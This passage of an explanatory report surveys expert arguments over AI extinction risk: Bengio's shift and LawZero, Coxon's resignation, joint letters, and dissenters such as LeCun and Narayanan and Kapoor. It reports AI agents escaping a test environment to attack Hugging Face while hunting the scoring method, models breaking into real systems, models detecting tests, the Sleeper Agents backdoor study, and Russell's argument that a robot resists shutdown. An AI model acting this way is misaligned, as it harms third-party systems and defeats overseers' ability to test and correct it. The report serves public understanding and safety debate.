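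When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 then did better at deliberate reasoning, although he had argued in his papers that such systems lacked something they needed for it. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had used more computing power and more or better data, and had changed nothing fundamental. Bengio had also spent over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He now thought, with 90 per cent confidence, that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He adopted Hinton's argument that digital machines would then surpass people because they can share what they learn so quickly. TIME reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and took all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

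His new range is narrow for someone whose last estimate had just turned out badly wrong, and it covers only the timing. His view of the danger depended more on the safety research he had begun to read. He found that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable, even though he and his colleagues were racing to build one.

Bengio thinks his self-image kept him from facing this earlier. Most people want to believe their work does good, he writes, and it hurts to think it may have contributed to something very destructive. He also says he often thinks about his 20-month-old grandson. These feelings help explain why he understood an argument in 2019 but acted on it only in 2023. But emotion could have distorted his judgement in either direction, since fear for his grandson may also make a disaster easier to imagine. Bengio accepts that biases probably still affect his thinking.

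Bengio had set out the argument in May 2023, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He reasons that brains are biological machines, so computers could in principle match them, and would then surpass them because of their greater speed and memory. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. Someone could therefore build a superintelligent system with goals of its own, and it could do catastrophic harm unless those goals included human well-being. In the simplest route he describes, a person who wants to kill huge numbers of people tells the system to do it. Bengio claims only that someone could build such a system, so a reader can accept every step and still think it very unlikely that anyone will.

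In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, he said he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". A year later, after many debates, including several with his friend LeCun, he was still not convinced. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he argued that, with so much at stake, people should have very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether to take precautions, but it is less helpful for estimating the risk, because people may be unable to prove that something is safe even when it is.

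In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with more than 15 researchers. Its main project is "Scientist AI", which LawZero (2025) describes as a system that learns to understand the world and answer questions truthfully, without acting in the world. It could also check AI agents' actions before they take them. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that by January 2026 the work had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". He was very confident that developers could build AI without hidden goals, though he admitted that few others who work on catastrophic risks agreed.

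One difficulty is that someone might turn a Scientist AI into a system that pursues goals, and companies would have a commercial reason to try. Bengio pointed out in a May 2023 essay that people could do this to a language model with little agency, and that a program called Auto-GPT had already shown how. He told Goldman that a technical solution is not enough, which is why LawZero has a board that includes the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The board can control what LawZero does with its own model, but it has no power over a company that copies the method.

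Bengio now has an institution, LawZero, to support, and some of its donors, including Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, fund work on existential risk. He reached his view two years before LawZero existed, so its funding can't explain why he changed his mind. It could affect what he says now, but a director trying to frighten donors would be unlikely to say, as he has, that he had become much more optimistic. His optimism favours his own project, though, and doesn't extend to what companies are doing. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that dangerous models that could evade human control were "on the horizon", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

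### Warnings from inside the companies

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems when the agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In August *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the testing organisation METR, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

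On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. He had been a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's most widely used models, and had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He switched to safety research a week before he left, but the change did not relieve what he called a "feeling of impending doom". He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that "the people building AI" sincerely thought it could kill everyone before 2030.

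The next day, Coxon told Axios that AI models can now detect when people are testing them, which makes them harder to monitor (*Scoop*, 2026). He also worried that the pressure to win the race leads companies to skip steps in their oversight. But he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His accusation against Anthropic is therefore more about its decision to race at all, and what he expects the race to lead to, than about any misconduct he witnessed.

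His claim about what "the people building AI" believe also fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. In the same thread, he said that many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them and felt they had to get there first (summarised in Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*). He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, but two of its senior researchers confirmed what he said about their colleagues. One of them, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees generally worried more (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). Senior staff may worry more because they know more about unreleased models. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so its most senior people may have been unusually worried from the start.

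Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. Axios notes that researchers who had earlier resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work and had presumably received their shares. Coxon still owns OpenAI shares, but his proposals would probably not help their price. He called for American companies to agree to slow down, and thought the Hugging Face attack had made such agreements more likely. He also said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

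Evan Hubinger, the other Anthropic researcher who backed him, put the risk at more than 10 per cent within a decade. In his reply, which IBTimes Australia quotes at length, he said present models posed a low risk of extinction. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and said it was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Free Press Journal reports that his estimate assumed no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown, but his reply as quoted does not include that condition. If he intended it, his overall estimate could be lower.

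Hubinger was already worried before the summer's incidents. In 2019 he and four colleagues described how a network might learn a goal of its own and behave well during training to keep it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), he and other researchers deliberately trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The experiment suggests that developers could struggle to remove deceptive behaviour once a model has it, but it does not show whether a model would develop such behaviour without being trained to.

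Hubinger kept his job. Critics accuse companies such as his of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would hurt smaller rivals. Those motives could explain why a company tolerates talk of extinction, but it is harder to see how Anthropic gains when the head of its alignment work says publicly that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one.

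Paul Christiano, who warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term, had also been worried for years. Semafor notes that in 2016 he wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings, and in 2021 he left OpenAI to found a research organisation. In a 2023 post called *My views on "doom"*, he gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover and a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI arriving. His new warning is therefore mainly about timing, which is still notable because he used to expect gradual progress. But he gave no figure this time, so nobody can tell whether his overall estimate has risen.

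### The joint texts

Since 2023 many of the same people have also put their names to shared statements. The table compares five of them.

| Date | Text | What it calls for | Signers or authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter, Future of Life Institute | A six-month stop to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 50,000 people within two months, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk |
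| May 2023 | One-sentence statement, Center for AI Safety | Making extinction risk from AI a global priority | Hundreds of researchers and public figures, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies |
| May 2024 | *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in *Science* | At least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use, and stronger government oversight | 25 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman |
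| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence, Future of Life Institute | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Russell and many public figures, including Steve Bannon and Prince Harry |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | US government support for tools to pace AI development | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies |

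The pause letter's main demand was precise, with a fixed length and a named model as the limit, but the reasons for it were much looser. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, phrased the main dangers as questions about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control of civilisation, so someone worried about any one of these could sign. The institute also wrote that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", without saying how confident or who "we" were. Signing did not commit anyone to much either. Musk signed despite having registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

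Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a statement that warned of the danger without calling for a pause. The statement, quoted in the newsletter Obsolete, begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed first, followed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman had not signed the pause letter, but he could sign this one because a "global priority" doesn't oblige any company to stop its work. The statement also doesn't specify how large the risk is. Someone who put it at only 0.1 per cent could sign in good conscience, since that chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 8 million. The signatures are therefore evidence that many experts think the risk deserves serious attention, but of hardly anything more precise.

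The *Science* paper is much more specific about remedies. Its 25 authors estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety, and they want companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use. They warn that uncontrolled progress could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". The paper gives no probability for either of these very different outcomes, and an author who feared only marginalisation could agree to the wording as easily as one who expected extinction.

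In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for far more than it had in 2023. Its new statement called for an open-ended ban on developing superintelligence, to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and "strong public buy-in", but did not say who would decide when either condition was met. The introduction listed concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedom to national security and extinction. That range helps explain how Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, could both sign the statement. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it.

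Employees of those companies wrote *Pacing the Frontier* after the OpenAI models had escaped from their test environment. The signers, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so it makes sense for employees to ask a government to act. The signers did not have to agree on when to use the tools or how much to slow down, so an employee could support the letter as a precaution and still want the next model as soon as possible.

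In September 2026 Hinton and Bengio, two of the best-known outside critics of the AI race, also wrote a paper whose coauthors included two leaders of companies in that race: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

### Why people signed the pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers of the March 2023 letter why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), they wrote to the first hundred signers with public email addresses and to nearly all the early signers from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signers.

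Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause, and some did not think it was the right step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

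They signed mainly to get other people to pay attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious without looking weak to their competitors. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

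Their own worries were often about present problems such as disinformation, fraud, people becoming attached to chatbots, lost jobs and military uses. Some accepted parts of the argument for existential risk without sharing the letter's emphasis on it. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, said that a system may satisfy its objective in a way its designers never wanted. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand thought that in some possible futures people would have only one chance to get things right. James Koppel, a software researcher, went much further. He opposed building any system more powerful than GPT-4 and said that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity would be too much.

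The study was a course project without peer review, and about three-quarters of the people contacted did not contribute. Signers with complicated reasons may have been more willing to explain themselves than those who simply agreed, and early signers may differ from the tens of thousands who signed later. The study can't show what share of all signers feared extinction, and neither can the number of signatures. Even in this small group, a newspaper could easily have attributed to several people a belief they did not hold. All of them did agree that AI development was moving too fast, which is closer to what the letter asked for.

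The findings apply less directly to the May 2023 statement because its single sentence names extinction, which signers could hardly have missed. Those signers clearly thought the risk deserved attention, though their estimates of its probability and their reasons for signing may have varied just as much.

### A report that records disagreement

The organisers of an open letter publish the names of people who signed it, but not of those who refused or wanted different wording. The International AI Safety Report gives experts more ways to respond, and it describes where they disagree. Governments commissioned it after a summit in Britain in November 2023, and Bengio chairs it. By July 2024 he was working with more than 70 experts and a panel from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The report reviews research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and which safeguards work,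 but does not recommend policies.

The January 2025 edition, for example, reports that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. All three groups could endorse that description. An open letter would have had to leave one group out or use wording vague enough to hide the disagreement.

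Bengio is one of the best-known people to warn of extinction, so a sceptic might expect a report he chairs to favour his side. The passage on loss of control partly guards against this by putting the view he rejects next to his own. Critics of the warnings can also cite the 2026 edition's conclusion that today's systems can't take over. But the method is better at showing what experts disagree about than how many are on each side, because a reader told that "some experts" hold each view can't tell whether they are a tenth of the field or half of it.

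### Sincerity and selection

The individual cases are most useful for showing why people changed their minds and whether they are sincere. Russell started from a general argument about objectives. Bengio had known that argument for years but took it seriously only after progress in AI surprised him. Coxon lost shares by resigning, so it is hard to believe he did it to promote Anthropic. But people can make large sacrifices for a mistaken belief, and LeCun has watched the same progress without becoming alarmed.

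The cases also get public attention because they are dramatic. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable resignation over safety, or mass statement, from the leading AI companies since 2023. It added that most of the earlier criticism was aimed at OpenAI and that Anthropic had largely avoided it. Newspapers don't report on researchers who consider the argument that AI could cause extinction, find it weak and go back to work, so we can't tell from such a count how common either reaction is.

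Not all of these researchers reached their views independently. Bengio read Russell and used Hinton's argument about digital minds, and Hubinger spoke up in reply to Coxon. Scientists normally learn from one another, and Bengio may have been right to find Hinton persuasive. But if Hinton's argument is flawed, Bengio's agreement partly repeats the same mistake.

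## Researchers who reject the extinction warning, and their reasons

In October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Yann LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the break-in and similar incidents had not changed his mind.

Other well-known dissenters have different reasons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that AI may matter as much as electricity did, but that its effects will take decades to arrive. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru think companies greatly exaggerate what their systems can do. Some of the dissenters' views conflict. LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually and is trying to build such machines, while Bender ridicules the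 idea.

Most of the disagreement with Hinton and Bengio is about whether present methods lead to superintelligence, whether a capable system would seek power, whether failures will come early enough to correct, and how fast AI gains power in the real world. Gebru and Bender also object to whose interests the warnings serve.

### Whether present methods lead to superintelligence

LeCun thinks language models learn from the wrong material, because text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and handling things. At a forum in Seoul on 12 October 2026, covered by the Korean outlet iNews24, he said that outside mathematics and software, today's AI only reproduces knowledge people already have. To do things nobody trained them to do, he said, robots will need a new kind of system that predicts what happens next.

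He also sees a flaw in how these models write. A language model produces its answer one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it. In lectures since 2023 LeCun has argued that if each piece has a small chance *e* of sending the answer off course, then for an answer of *n* pieces:

chance of a correct answer = (1 − e)ⁿ

If *e* is 0.1 per cent, an answer of 1,000 pieces has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 5,000 pieces has less than a 1 per cent chance. But the formula holds only if errors are independent and a model never recovers from one. Developers now train models to check their work and start again when something looks wrong, so a model can make many mistakes and still reach a correct answer.

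LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is a problem for his argument, because AI research depends heavily on both. A model good at both might help invent the kind of system he says is missing. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at LeCun's former employer, Meta, expects something like this. In November 2026 he wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that coming models could automate AI research, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A week earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had said he believed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, though nobody had verified the proof.

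On the other side, *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their essays, lists an August 2026 study which concluded that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The agents managed the engineering in both test cases, but the scientists who had originally worked on the questions rejected the results. Two cases is a very small sample, and findings about what AI can't do have tended to go out of date quickly.

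The psychologist Steven Pinker objects more generally that intelligence is not a single quantity that rises from animals to people to superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. The blogger Scott Alexander replies, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point pass human beings. This is a fair answer to Pinker's claim that intelligence isn't a single quantity, but a weaker one to his point about experiments. Even a brilliant system would have to wait for some results, though this would only slow a superintelligence down, not make one impossible.

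Another blogger, theahura (2026), argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the debate depends entirely on whether AI will keep acquiring abilities until it has the full human range. He suggests that developers could get there simply by paying people to record themselves doing a task, then training AI on the recordings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Three AI Pills*, likewise traces most sincere disagreement about AI to different expectations of what it will be able to do. LeCun is an important exception, because he expects very capable machines but isn't afraid of them.

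The evidence so far favours people who expected fast progress from present methods. Even the commentator Richard Hanania, who doubts that AI is transforming the world, writes in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that they "have clearly been correct". Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. This progress does not prove that the same methods will lead to superintelligence, and the evidence against LeCun's narrower claim, that these models understand the physical world poorly, is much weaker.

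### Whether a capable system would seek power

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Our ancestors lived in groups and competed for rank, and intelligence helped them win, so in humans intelligence and that drive often go together. A machine has no such history, they argued, and engineers have no reason to give it the drive to dominate.

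LeCun also described a design in a 2022 paper and in later talks. The system would consider several plans, use a model of the world to predict the result of each, and carry out the plan whose predicted result has the lowest total penalty. Part of the penalty would measure how badly the plan does the task. The rest would come from guardrails, which are penalties that engineers fix in advance and that training cannot change.

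Suppose a kitchen robot can chop vegetables quickly, at a task cost of 1, or slowly, at a cost of 3. The quick plan swings the knife close to a person, which adds a penalty of 100, so the robot compares 101 with 3 and chops slowly. Engineers would add guardrails as they discovered new problems, and LeCun often compares this with how they gradually made jet engines reliable. In Seoul he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets.

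The same arithmetic goes wrong when the objective leaves something out, which is Russell's point. If a third plan costs 2 and does harm that nobody thought to penalise, the robot will choose it over the slow one. Russell also answered LeCun in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019. He wrote that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no drive to dominate, because it can't fetch coffee if it is dead.

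LeCun's position on safety also depends on his being right that language models are a dead end, which would give engineers time to develop his safer design. If he is wrong, the first very powerful systems may lack the fixed guardrails he relies on. He said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers, but Hubinger's 2024 experiment suggests that such training can leave harmful behaviour in place.

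Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that the frightening examples make sense. In a 2019 *New York Times* essay, she discussed one of Russell's, which is almost the same as Hinton's story about carbon dioxide. She found it implausible that a machine could be clever enough to outwit humanity but lack the common sense to understand the request. In people, intelligence develops together with goals, feelings and social experience, and she doubts that anyone can greatly increase intelligence without them.

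The Hugging Face attack gives some support to the usual reply, that a system can understand what people want without acting on it. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation pointed to extreme persistence on hard tasks, unauthorised communication and "reward hacking" (getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure). Agents that look for how a test is scored may fully understand what the test is for. Mitchell could fairly answer that these agents were far from superintelligent, and that cheating on a test is very different from killing people.

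Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, tested a version of the carbon dioxide story. He wrote in his newsletter in December 2023 that he had given GPT-4 a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, then told it that cutting emissions was urgent and that humans were the main cause of them. The model never used the command, however he phrased the request, and instead suggested things like a publicity campaign. This is decent evidence that an ordinary chatbot doesn't take such a goal literally. It is weaker evidence about agents that pursue a goal for days, or about models that can tell when someone is testing them.

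Ng also complained that year that the arguments for extinction were frustratingly vague and came down to "it could happen". He wrote that he couldn't disprove them any more than he could prove that radio signals from Earth won't lead aliens to find and destroy us. The complaint has some force against Bengio's argument about rogue AI, which is only that somebody could build such a system. The comparison with aliens is weaker now than it was in 2023, because AI agents have since broken into a real company, while there is still no sign of aliens.

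The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the weakest step in the argument for extinction is often the last, from a powerful AI to the death of everyone. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* discusses his observation that most of the insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. Estimating the risk from an engineered virus, for example, requires knowledge of both biology and what future AI can do, so a programmer and a biologist would each lack part of the expertise. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030 but accepts that AI poses many real risks. He thinks Coxon was in a position to say how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but that some of Coxon's other claims went beyond his expertise.

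LeCun told Forlini that the agents in the summer incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". That is true of their goal, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Still, they were looking for information about a test, and there is no sign that they tried to keep control of anything. Olson criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for writing about the agents' frustration, "conspiracy" and "sacrifice", and points out that none of their behaviour requires emotion. Russell would agree that it doesn't, and would say that this is why the problem is hard to rule out.

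### Whether failures will come early enough to correct

Step-by-step engineering works only if the early failures are survivable, and LeCun is confident that they will be. He said in Seoul that AI improves gradually in many different fields, and that a machine with superhuman powers therefore can't suddenly appear and take over.

Kapoor and Narayanan call a similar idea their continuity hypothesis, and argue that the summer's incidents support it. The agents misbehaved when they were far from able to do serious harm, they were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states are investigating.

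Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish alignment, which changes the model to make it less likely to do harm, from control, which puts external limits on what it can do, for example by cutting off its internet access. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. LeCun agrees that the incidents were "totally preventable" and blames "leaky and horribly designed" test environments.

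There are two problems with taking comfort from this. First, according to Olson, OpenAI had noticed warning signs months earlier and not acted on them. A small failure helps only if somebody responds to it, and a company that neglects preventable problems gives people some reason to worry about how it will handle harder ones. Second, the sample is biased toward agents that left traces, since an agent that hid successfully would not appear in anyone's report.

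*Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), The Nation's article on the incidents, quotes Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, as doubting that there will be another warning as clear as this one. Many safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason in ways that people can't read, which would make later failures harder to notice. If so, the gradual improvement that LeCun finds reassuring could also make agents better at concealment.

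Narayanan and Kapoor have moved somewhat closer to the people they disagree with. In 2025 they wrote that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In September 2026 they said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and call for urgent research on control because existing methods won't be enough for more capable agents. They still expect this to work, with the right investment and policies. The events of 2026 so far support their view of the timing, since failures did come before catastrophe. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether companies will change their behaviour.

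### How fast AI gains power in the real world

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) treats the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products and people's decisions to adopt them as separate stages, each with its own limit on speed. A better model can appear overnight, but a hospital has to buy a product, test it, train its staff and work out who is responsible for mistakes. The shortage of radiologists after Hinton's 2016 forecast fits this account well.

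Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, what it is in a position to change. A model might invest money better than any banker and still have no power over a bank until someone gives it access to the accounts. They therefore see AI as a tool that people can keep control of, and they expect controlling it to make up more and more of human work. A survey of AI experts found a similar split between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

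The word "normal" is confusing here, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable. The essay describes only the outcome they consider the median and gives no probabilities, partly because they think such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Readers can infer little from a median about the worst tenth of outcomes. Hinton also thinks people will probably be fine if they do the right thing, so he could accept much of the essay's forecast and keep his 10 per cent estimate. They disagree more sharply about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures designed for a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal, whereas Hinton and Bengio have called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

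Critics dispute the comparison with earlier technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that gradual effects don't show that AI resembles those technologies. Brianna Rosen of the University of Oxford says that past technological revolutions are a poor guide to the speed and scale of this one, according to Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*.

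Slow adoption protects only against AI systems that can't act until someone adopts them. Hugging Face, for example, had not chosen to use OpenAI's agents. Kapoor and Narayanan partly recognise this, and now single out cyberattacks as an urgent risk because agents can carry them out on their own. They add that most cybercriminals use fairly simple methods and find it harder to make money from a break-in than to break in. An AI with stolen access would face a similar problem, because access to computers doesn't by itself give it factories, soldiers or a food supply. It might get some of these by persuading or paying people, or companies might hand more and more decisions to AI because their rivals were doing so.

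The economic record so far supports the slower view. Hanania asks why much better models have not brought growth, job losses or radical changes to daily life. The record on hacking, however, supports the faster view. The economic record is good evidence against predictions that AI will soon transform everything, but it may be less relevant to extinction than the hacking record, because a takeover would resemble an attack more than a commercial transaction.

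### Whom the warnings serve

Gebru was criticizing the industry well before the current alarm about extinction. Google hired her in 2018, and she left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper she wrote with Bender and others on the risks of large language models. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and in 2026 she won a Right Livelihood Award.

In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that executives such as Altman and Amodei market faulty, unreliable systems as "superintelligent", then lobby to regulate themselves and so avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, she also thinks that OpenAI uses advanced mathematical results to impress people who can't judge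 them, and that politicians respond to press releases without asking mathematicians. In a later CNN interview, summarised in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she also objects to treating AI as a matter of national security, which can take decisions about it out of public debate.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* that "doomers" and "boosters" are fundamentally alike, because both believe AI is inevitable, autonomous and powerful. In September 2026, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney repeated the book's judgment in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, saying that the evidence for the doomers' scenarios is thin or even nonexistent. It is defensible to call the evidence for extinction thin, but "nonexistent" is harder to defend after a summer in which AI agents attacked a company nobody had told them to attack.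 In the same newsletter, however, the three writers recommend an article that disputes the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment".

Their argument is strongest on responsibility. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who focus on "rogue" agents instead of management's decisions may make it easier for the company to claim that nobody was at fault. Bender also objects, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that journalists treat people in the industry as experts and put critics in a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, says in the same article that regulating for "a future fantasy" means giving up on the technology people already have. Researchers have since tested experimentally whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

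This argument doesn't settle whether the risk is real, because a company can profit from a true claim. The motive also fits company executives much better than it fits Hinton or Coxon. LeCun doesn't think the warnings are good for business, and calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He does agree with Gebru about regulation. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports that he worries most that large companies will shape it to protect themselves from new competitors.

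### Interests on both sides

LeCun now runs one of those competitors, AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models. He therefore gains if investors believe language models are a dead end and if regulators leave small firms alone. Most people in this debate have some stake of this kind. A stake matters more in judging a person's view if it came before the view and if the person has never said anything against their own interest.

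| Who | What they may gain | What suggests the stake isn't the whole explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | The success of AMI Labs | He held much the same views at Meta, which was building language models |
| Ng | Returns from his fund for AI start-ups | He dismissed fears of killer robots in 2015, before he had the fund, though he already worked in the industry |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Sales of a book planned for 2027; their newsletter also has the theory's name | They published a list of what they got wrong |
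| Bender and Gebru | Book sales and standing as critics of the industry | They criticised language models before ChatGPT, and Gebru lost her position at Google |
| Hinton | A reputation now tied to his warning | He was already famous, and left a job to speak freely |
| Bengio | Support for LawZero | He changed his mind two years before founding it |
| Amodei and Altman | A higher value for companies that sell powerful AI | Their warnings also frighten the public and invite regulation |
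| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI | Donations and sales of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yudkowsky gave the warning for many years when it brought him little attention |

Book royalties are tiny compared with the value of OpenAI or Anthropic, so the companies deserve the closest scrutiny, both when they warn of danger and when they promise that they can manage it. Reputational stakes are more evenly spread, because almost everyone in the table has taken a public position that would be embarrassing to abandon. That makes the partial retreat by Narayanan and Kapoor, and Bengio's new optimism about his own method, more informative than another repetition of an old view.

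LeCun also told Forlini that people in AI safety usually "have an agenda to push", and said he meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has long worried about AI. He pointed out that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. That organisation has funded both Russell's research centre and LawZero, so the marriage links a leading AI company to people who warn about AI. Daniela's brother, Dario Amodei, denies being an effective altruist. LeCun called him "deluded" and said that people in the AI labs were having "mental issues". The *Financial Times* reported that some staff at the leading labs and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm, but this is better evidence that their fears are sincere than that they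 are mistaken.

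## What surveys of AI researchers show

Hinton, LeCun and the others who argue in public are a few dozen people in a field where tens of thousands publish. Surveys estimate how common each view is by putting the same questions to many researchers.

The largest repeated survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In *FAQ*, a defence of her methods, Grace explains that her team lists everyone who recently published at certain leading AI conferences, finds as many email addresses as it can and writes to each person. The 2023 invitation said the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. To get more replies, the team sends several reminders and offers about $50.

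The survey has too many questions for one sitting, so each person gets a random selection. A question may have only a few hundred answers even though hardly anyone skipped it. Everyone gets some version of the question about extinction. The basic version covers extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, has no time limit, and accepts any number from 0 to 100.

A survey like this measures opinion, and Grace herself says the forecasts are only rough estimates. She thinks they are worth having because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. A survey can test that claim, though not whether the worry is justified.

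### The results since 2012

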